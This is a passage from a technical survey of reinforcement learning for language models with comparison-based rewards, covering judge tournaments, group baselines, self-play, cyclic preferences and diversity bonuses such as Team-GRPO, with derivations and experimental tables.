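The judge that supplied the rewards also graded these reports. To check for overfitting to that judge, Yang and colleagues had a newer Qwen model regrade the reports from the one-epoch models. Tournament models scored 38.6 to 43.1, all-pairs comparison 35.5 and GDPO 33.5. GRPO with item-by-item scores, the best pointwise method according to the training judge, fell to 24.2, the lowest score of any trained model. These results support the tournament method and suggest that the GRPO model had partly overfit to the training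 judge. However, the newer judge comes from the same model family, and it did not regrade the two-epoch models, where GDPO had caught up.

Comparisons had a smaller lead on medical questions. On HealthBench Professional, the best pointwise method scored 50.6, all-pairs comparison 51.7 and the tournaments 51.1 to 52.5. Tournaments also beat GRPO when Yang and colleagues used a smaller policy or trained with the newer judge, but those experiments did not include GDPO, the strongest pointwise method after two epochs.

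Training with comparisons took much longer. One epoch averaged 11.5 hours with pointwise scores, 59.7 to 73.1 hours with one to four pairwise knockouts, and 88.6 hours with all pairs. Judging alone does not explain the difference, because a single knockout took 48 hours longer than pointwise scoring, while each additional knockout added only three to five hours for seven more comparisons per prompt. Longer reports or a less efficient implementation may account for the rest.

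### Graders and baselines

The experiments differ in how independent their graders were and which methods they tested as alternatives. The table leaves out minor tests.

| Study | Main graders of the trained models | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-5; a checker on IFEval | GRPO |
| Niu and colleagues | A writing critic; answer keys in mathematics | GRPO and other group methods |
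| Jia and colleagues | Reward model, WritingBench and human raters | GRPO |
| Cao and colleagues | Role-play benchmarks | PPO and GRPO |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two judges, including the training judge | GRPO and GSPO, another group method |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mathematics and programming benchmarks | Checked answers alone; a judge alone |
| Yang and colleagues | Training judge; another Qwen model | GRPO, Dr. GRPO and GDPO |

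Of the studies in the table, only Jia and colleagues' had people compare models trained on the two kinds of reward, using 166 prompts. Zhang and colleagues used human evaluation to check their graders, which agreed with people 73.9 per cent of the time. They also report a test on requests from the mapping service Amap, where a "core business metric" for open-ended travel planning rose from 69 to 80 per cent. That test did not include a model trained on pointwise scores, so it shows that the training worked but not that comparisons were responsible.

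PPO, used in the role-play experiments, is the only alternative in the table that normally has a critic. It received pointwise rewards, so that comparison changed both the reward and the baseline. Qi and colleagues found that a critic did at least as well as a group average with pointwise rubric rewards, but none of these seven studies trained a critic to predict the outcome of comparisons. BRPO comes closest to separating the choice of reward from the choice of baseline, because it learned from comparisons without subtracting a group average.

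## What is a model trained to do when its reward depends on its groupmates?

A pointwise judge gives an essay the same score whatever else is in the group, but an essay's win rate is higher among weak essays than among strong ones. Win rates, ranks and originality bonuses therefore break the condition that a baseline be independent of the response it adjusts. Gao and colleagues worked out what a group method optimises when this condition fails.

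### A response's effect on the others

Suppose the policy samples $K$ independent responses, and the reward $r_k$ of response $k$ may depend on the whole group. Let $\text{own}(y)$ be the reward that a response $y$ can expect for itself, and $\text{ext}(y)$ the total reward that its groupmates can expect when $y$ is in the group:

$$\text{own}(y) = \mathbb{E}[r_1 \mid y_1 = y], \qquad \text{ext}(y) = \mathbb{E}[\,r_2 + r_3 + \dots + r_K \mid y_1 = y\,]$$

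The name "ext" is short for externality, the economist's word for an effect on others.

Let $J$ be the expected average reward of the group. All $K$ responses come from the same policy, so a change in its parameters affects every one of them. With $s_k$ again standing for the direction that makes response $k$ more likely, the true gradient is

$$\nabla J = \frac1K\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_j r_j\Big)\Big(\sum_k s_k\Big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_j r_j\Big)s_1\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\text{own}(y)+\text{ext}(y))\,s(y)\big]$$

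The second step holds because the responses are interchangeable. With a leave-one-out baseline, each response instead contributes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(r_1 - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=2}^{K} r_j\Big)s_1\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\text{own}(y) - \frac{1}{K-1}\,\text{ext}(y)\Big)s(y)\Big]$$

A baseline from outside the group leaves only $\text{own}(y)$. All these updates have the form

$$g_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[(\text{own}(y)+\alpha\,\text{ext}(y))\,s(y)\big]$$

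where $\alpha$ is $+1$ for the true gradient, 0 without a group baseline, and $-1/(K-1)$ for RLOO and for GRPO without division by the standard deviation.

If each reward depends only on its own response, $\text{ext}(y)$ is the same for every $y$. A constant contributes nothing to the expected update, so $\alpha$ makes no difference, which is the classical result. Otherwise, the sign of $\alpha$ matters. With a group baseline $\alpha$ is negative, so lowering its groupmates' rewards makes a response more likely. Its value is $-1$ in a group of two and $-1/7$ in a group of eight, and it approaches 0 as the group grows without ever reaching $+1$.

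Gao and colleagues describe this as a zero-sum tournament because each response's payoff is its reward minus the average of the others' rewards, so the payoffs add up to zero. A developer might reasonably want to credit a response for its effect on the whole group ($\alpha = 1$), or only for its own reward against fixed groupmates ($\alpha = 0$), but there is no obvious reason to credit it for making the other responses score worse.

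### Win rates always average one half

When a judge compares every pair in a group, each comparison produces one win. The win rates therefore add up to $K/2$ in every group, good or bad, and

$$\text{ext}(y) = \frac K2 - \text{own}(y), \qquad \text{own}(y)+\alpha\,\text{ext}(y) = (1-\alpha)\,\text{own}(y) + \text{constant}$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the true gradient of the average reward is zero, because the average is one half under every policy.

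GRPO still changes the policy. The group mean is always 0.5, so a response's advantage is its win rate minus 0.5, and the expected update favours responses that tend to beat the current policy's other responses. This amounts to self-play in which the policy learns to beat a frozen copy of itself that is replaced after each step.

Suppose a policy can give only two responses to a prompt, A and B, and the judge prefers A to B 80 per cent of the time. When the judge compares two copies of the same response, each wins half the time.

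| Probability of A | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.503 | 0.203 | 0.50 |

The policy improves from top to bottom, but the average reward stays flat and the reward for the better response falls, because A is increasingly compared with copies of itself. A flat reward curve therefore doesn't mean that training has stalled. Evenly spaced ranks also keep the average reward flat. If the developer adds another reward, such as one for correct formatting, only that reward can move the curve. The group baseline then also multiplies the win rate's nominal weight relative to the other reward by $K/(K-1)$, a 14 per cent increase with groups of eight.

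Self-play can work with a judge that scores each response separately. Wang and colleagues converted a reward model's scores for individual images into win rates within each group and trained on those. This greatly reduced the drift towards dark pictures that appeared when they trained on the scores directly. However, the conversion preserves the order of the scores, so the image with the highest score still beats all the others. With enough training and no KL penalty, training on win rates should lead to the same policy as training on the scores directly.

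### When self-play finds the preferred response

If one response beats every other more than half the time, social choice theorists call it a Condorcet winner. Until it is the only response left, its win rate against any mixture of responses is above one half, so its expected advantage is positive.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) analysed this kind of training before it became common in language models. Its method rewards each sample with its win rate against other samples from the same policy. The target is the minimax winner, a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy. A minimax winner always exists, though it may have to choose randomly among several responses. If one response beats every other in pairwise comparisons (a Condorcet winner), the minimax winner always gives that response.

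They prove that the average of all the policies from $T$ training steps comes within $2\,\text{Reg}(T)/T$ of the minimax winner. $\text{Reg}(T)$ is the learning algorithm's regret, or how much worse it did over the run than the best fixed choice in hindsight. For standard algorithms the error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, so halving it takes four times as many steps. If one option beats all the others by a clear margin and the others are closer to each other than that, the error falls in proportion to $1/T$, so halving it takes only twice as many steps.

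Swamy and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, not language models. When a fixed reward determined the preferences, training on win rates worked at least as well as training on a continually updated reward model. When they flipped some of the preferences at random, win rates matched the reward model in some environments and did noticeably worse in others. A win rate comes from only a handful of samples, so it can't average out noise over many comparisons as a reward model does.

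### Cyclic preferences

A judge, or a population of users, might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can represent this, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The minimax winner gives each response a third of the time.

If the preferences are certain and the policy gives A, B and C with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, their win rates are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.60. C does best because A is so common. As C spreads, B becomes the best response, then A, and the cycle begins again. A simple model of the updates shows that it need not die out. Let each step multiply the probability of response $y$ by a factor that grows with its win rate $w(y)$:

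$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,e^{\eta w(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,e^{\eta w(y')} \ge e^{\eta/2}$$

The three win rates always add up to 1.5, so a step multiplies the product of the three probabilities by $e^{1.5\eta}/Z^3$. This factor is at most 1 because the average win rate is one half. The product is largest when the three probabilities are equal. If steps were infinitely small, the product would stay constant and the policy would circle this equal mixture forever. Actual steps are larger, so the product shrinks and the policy spirals outwards until it gives almost nothing but A for a while, then almost nothing but C.

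*From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) proves the general version for infinitely small steps. If some equilibrium gives every option a positive probability, the policy keeps returning close to where it started. If none does, the probabilities of options that appear in no equilibrium fall toward zero. So self-play can discard the bad responses and still cycle among the good ones. Language model training follows a related but different rule, because its responses share parameters.

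Swamy and colleagues' guarantee is consistent with this because it applies to the average policy. In one of their experiments, a simulated four-legged robot moved over a plane, and one position beat another if it was slightly ahead around a circle. During training, the robot's final position swept out full circles. The average policy matched the minimax winner, which covers all directions equally, but the policy at any one point in training moved the robot in a single direction.

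Averaging is impractical for a language model because, as *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) points out, it would mean storing all the past models and running them to produce each response. Later work has therefore looked for methods whose final policy converges. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove this for an "optimistic" update, which uses the last change in win rates to predict the next one. Their proof requires an equilibrium that gives every possible response some probability, which is strange for text because nearly all possible responses are nonsense that any sensible judge would reject.

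A KL penalty can also stop the cycling, by pulling the policy towards a fixed reference model. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) proves that in self-play with groups of two and a leave-one-out baseline, the final policy converges if the penalty is strong enough. With a weak penalty in rock–paper–scissors, the policy repeatedly moved towards and away from the equilibrium. The paper leaves open whether convergence requires its condition or whether a better proof could relax it. Its own method, Nash Prox, adds a second penalty for moving away from a running average of the policy's recent parameters.

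How much this matters depends on how often real preferences are cyclic. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) calculate that if at least three people each rank the responses partly at random, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. With three people, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ responses. But the model of random rankings leaves little room for large differences in quality that people agree on, and a cycle among mediocre responses does no harm if a better response beats them all.

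Judges' measured consistency varies. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of only 2 per cent in a set of GPT-4o labels. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo's preferences became less consistent as the models being compared came closer in quality, and that the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was less consistent throughout. Responses in a training group come from a single policy, so they are probably close in quality and hard to judge consistently. Some inconsistent verdicts are only noise, though. Training responds to the average verdict, and a judge that sometimes errs at random can still have perfectly consistent preferences on average.

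### Fixed anchors

Comparing every response with the same fixed anchor avoids these complications. Each reward then depends only on its own response, so the baseline is valid, the average reward can rise, and the model has a stable objective to maximise.

The objective depends on the anchor. In the cyclic example, a policy trained against B learns to give A, although C beats A every time. An anchor also becomes less informative as the policy improves, as the final comparisons by Tiapkin and colleagues illustrate. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with Nash Prox and two other methods that learn from fresh pairs of responses. One of these, Online IPO, is equivalent to plain self-play with groups of two. A larger Gemma model judged the results.

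| Method | Wins against the starting model | Wins against Nash Prox |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 93.3% | 46.6% |
| Online IPO | 93.6% | 43.7% |
| Nash Prox | 94.3% | – |

The three methods' results against the starting model are within the margin of error of each other. Head to head, Nash Prox beat Online IPO 56 to 44. These figures leave out about 40 per cent of the comparisons, in which the judge's verdict changed when the responses were shown in a different order.

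An anchor can therefore be more useful for monitoring than for training. A developer who trains on win rates within the group can occasionally compare the policy with an old checkpoint to see progress that the reward curve cannot show. Once the policy nearly always beats that checkpoint, the developer can replace it. The anchor has to stay fixed between replacements, because a reference response from the current policy, as in BRPO, improves along with the policy and turns the comparison back into self-play.

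### Diversity bonuses

If 60 per cent of users prefer A and 40 per cent prefer B, A is the Condorcet winner, and self-play leads to a policy that never gives B. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) shows that this limits what a user gains from asking for several responses, since they may all be the same. Larger groups don't help, because the two-player solution is still an equilibrium in a game where each player's payoff is its average win rate against several others.

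Cai and Zheng propose a different game, in which a response wins only if the user prefers it to all $k$ of the other players' responses. If $k$ responses are sampled from the policy at the symmetric equilibrium, the probability that the user likes one of them at least as well as any single rival response is at least $k/(k+1)$. For four samples, that is at least 80 per cent. They prove this but have not trained a language model this way.

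A more common approach is to add a bonus for differing from the rest of the group, as Cao and colleagues do for role-play. Suppose each response has a quality $f(y)$ and a bonus equal to its average distance $d$ from its groupmates, weighted by $\lambda$:

$$r_k = f(y_k) + \frac{\lambda}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k} d(y_k,y_j)$$

Let $D(y)$ be the average distance between $y$ and a random sample from the policy. A response's own bonus is $\lambda D(y)$ on average. Distance is mutual, so the response also adds $\lambda D(y)$ to its groupmates' bonuses, spread over the $K-1$ of them. The identity then gives

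$$\text{own}(y)+\alpha\,\text{ext}(y) = f(y) + (1+\alpha)\,\lambda D(y) + \text{constant}$$

The true gradient gives the bonus a weight of 2. GRPO gives it $1 - 1/(K-1)$, so the share it keeps is

$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

The share that remains is 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight. It never reaches one half, which is the share that remains without a group baseline.

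Gao and colleagues tested the formula on prompts that asked Qwen3.5-9B to pick one of four options with qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The bonus was the share of groupmates that picked a different option, with $\lambda = 1$. The table gives the probabilities that the theory predicts after training.

| Update | Share of bonus kept | Best option | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
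| GRPO, $K=2$ | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, $K=4$ | 1/3 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, $K=8$ | 3/7 | 79.2% | 20.8% | 0 | 0 |
| No group baseline | 1/2 | 75% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| True gradient | 1 | 53.75% | 28.75% | 13.75% | 3.75% |

In each of the 12 runs with an exact prediction, the trained model came very close to it, with differences across the four options adding up to no more than 0.018.

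Groups of two show most plainly what goes wrong. The distance between two responses is the same from either side, so both get the same bonus, and subtracting the average removes it. Some methods multiply quality by diversity instead, with a reward of $q_k(1+\lambda d)$. The first response's advantage is then

$$A_1 = \tfrac12 (q_1-q_2)(1+\lambda d)$$

If both answers have a quality of 0.8, the advantage is zero whether they are completely different or word-for-word copies. If the qualities are 0.9 and 0.8 and $\lambda = 2$, the better answer's advantage is 0.05 when the two are identical in content ($d=0$) and 0.15 when they are completely different ($d=1$). The bonus triples the push towards the better answer when the pair is most diverse, so raising $\lambda$ makes the policy less varied. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, since it keeps only the sign of the difference.

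### Crediting each response for its effect on the group

Gao and colleagues' correction, Team-GRPO, compares the group's total reward with what it would have been without the response. Let $R(\mathcal G)$ be the total for the group $\mathcal G$, and $R(\mathcal G\setminus y_k)$ the total after removing response $k$ and recalculating the others' rewards. The advantage is

$$A_k = R(\mathcal G) - \frac{K}{K-1}\,R(\mathcal G\setminus y_k)$$

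This is $K$ times the change the response makes to the group's average reward. The second term doesn't depend on response $k$, so it is a valid baseline, and the expected update follows the true gradient.

For example, three of four responses might give answer A while the fourth gives B. Each has a quality of 1 and earns a bonus equal to the share of its groupmates whose answers differ. Each A earns 1.33 and B earns 2, for a total of 6. Without B, the three As earn a total of 3, so B's advantage is $6 - \tfrac43 \times 3 = 2$. Without one of the As, the rest earn 5, so each A has an advantage of −0.67. A leave-one-out baseline would give B +0.67 and each A −0.22. The signs are the same, but the correction makes the bonus count three times as much.

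For bonuses calculated from pairs, the correction needs only some extra arithmetic, because all the distances are already known. A judge that scores the whole group at once would need $K$ more calls, each leaving out one response. The corrected updates are also noisier, with 1.1 to 2.1 times the variance of RLOO for groups of four or more, and 5.3 times for groups of three, in Gao and colleagues' exact calculations.

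When a group has only two responses, removing one leaves the other with nothing to differ from. The algorithm then estimates the baseline from the remaining response's quality and averages over the batch. A learned predictor for each prompt reduced the mean squared advantage by only a further 7 per cent, so Gao and colleagues concluded that a critic was not worth using here.

### Survey answers and open-ended prompts

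They first tested the correction on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who gave each answer. The model answers as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and its answers should vary as much as the real ones do. If $t(y)$ is the real share for answer $y$, the reward is $2t(y)$ minus the share of groupmates that gave the same answer. The expected reward is highest when the policy's probabilities match the real shares.

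The table gives the predicted policy for a question with real shares of 45, 30, 15 and 10 per cent, and the measured error on 510 new questions. The error is the squared distance between the model's answer probabilities and the real shares. Every method used 256 responses per training step.

| Method | $K$ | Predicted shares | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.197 |
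| GRPO | 2 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0.491 |
| GRPO | 4 | 72.5, 27.5, 0, 0 | 0.181 |
| GRPO | 8 | 67.5, 32.5, 0, 0 | 0.179 |
| No group baseline | 2 | 63.3, 33.3, 3.3, 0 | 0.131 |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 45, 30, 15, 10 | 0.081 |
| Team-GRPO | 4 | 45, 30, 15, 10 | 0.074 |
| Team-GRPO | 8 | 45, 30, 15, 10 | 0.077 |

With groups of two, GRPO made the model much worse than before training. On 97 per cent of the test items, at least nine in ten of its samples gave the same answer. Larger groups prevented this collapse, but the error was still more than twice Team-GRPO's. Poly-EPO, an earlier method that follows the same gradient but needs more than two samples, did about as well as Team-GRPO with groups of four and eight. Team-GRPO's special benefit is therefore that it works with groups of two.

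The second test, NoveltyBench, uses open-ended prompts with many good responses. The reward was a reward model's quality score multiplied by a diversity bonus. The trained model wrote ten responses to each of 400 prompts. The benchmark counted how many were really different and calculated a "utility" by adding up the quality of the new ones.

| Model | Utility | Different responses out of 10 | Quality of first response |
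|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, $K=2$ | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, $K=2$ | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, $K=8$ | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, $K=8$ | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

Asked for a random prime number below 50, the GRPO model trained on pairs answered 23 in seven of ten samples, while the Team-GRPO model named six different primes. Claude Sonnet 5.5, as an independent judge on 100 of the prompts, also rated Team-GRPO's sets of responses higher at both group sizes, although the gap in utility at $K=8$ was small.

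Models trained with GRPO wrote the better first response in every comparison. A developer whose chatbot shows each user one answer might therefore prefer GRPO without the diversity bonus. The bonus matters when the developer wants variety for its own sake. Both experiments used a single 9-billion-parameter model, trained for at most 200 steps.

### Where the correction adds little or nothing

For a simple additive bonus, a developer can get the same expected update from RLOO or GRPO by multiplying $\lambda$ by $2(K-1)/(K-2)$, which is 3 for groups of four and 7/3 for groups of eight. No multiplier works for groups of two. When the reward multiplies quality by diversity, as on NoveltyBench, no multiplier is exactly right at any group size. But in Gao and colleagues' calculations with rewards of this kind, the best multiplier recovered 89 per cent of the achievable objective for groups of four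 and 96 per cent for groups of eight. On NoveltyBench, they tried several values of $\lambda$ for GRPO only with groups of two, and even the best value left the utility below the untrained model's. With groups of eight, tuning might have closed much of the gap.

For pure win rates, Team-GRPO would stop training altogether. The total is $K/2$ for the full group and $(K-1)/2$ without response $k$, so every advantage is

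$$A_k = \frac K2 - \frac{K}{K-1}\cdot\frac{K-1}{2} = 0$$

This is the correct gradient of an average that cannot change, but GRPO's update is the useful one here because the goal is to find responses that beat the current ones. Gao and colleagues classify win rates within the group as harmless on their own.

A reward that combines win rates with a diversity bonus needs a method between GRPO and Team-GRPO. GRPO would learn only from the win rates when groups have two responses, and Team-GRPO would learn only from the bonus at any group size. Gao and colleagues also give an estimator for $\alpha = 0$, which recalculates the groupmates' rewards without the response and subtracts their average. It credits each response with its own win rate and bonus, but not with its effect on the others.
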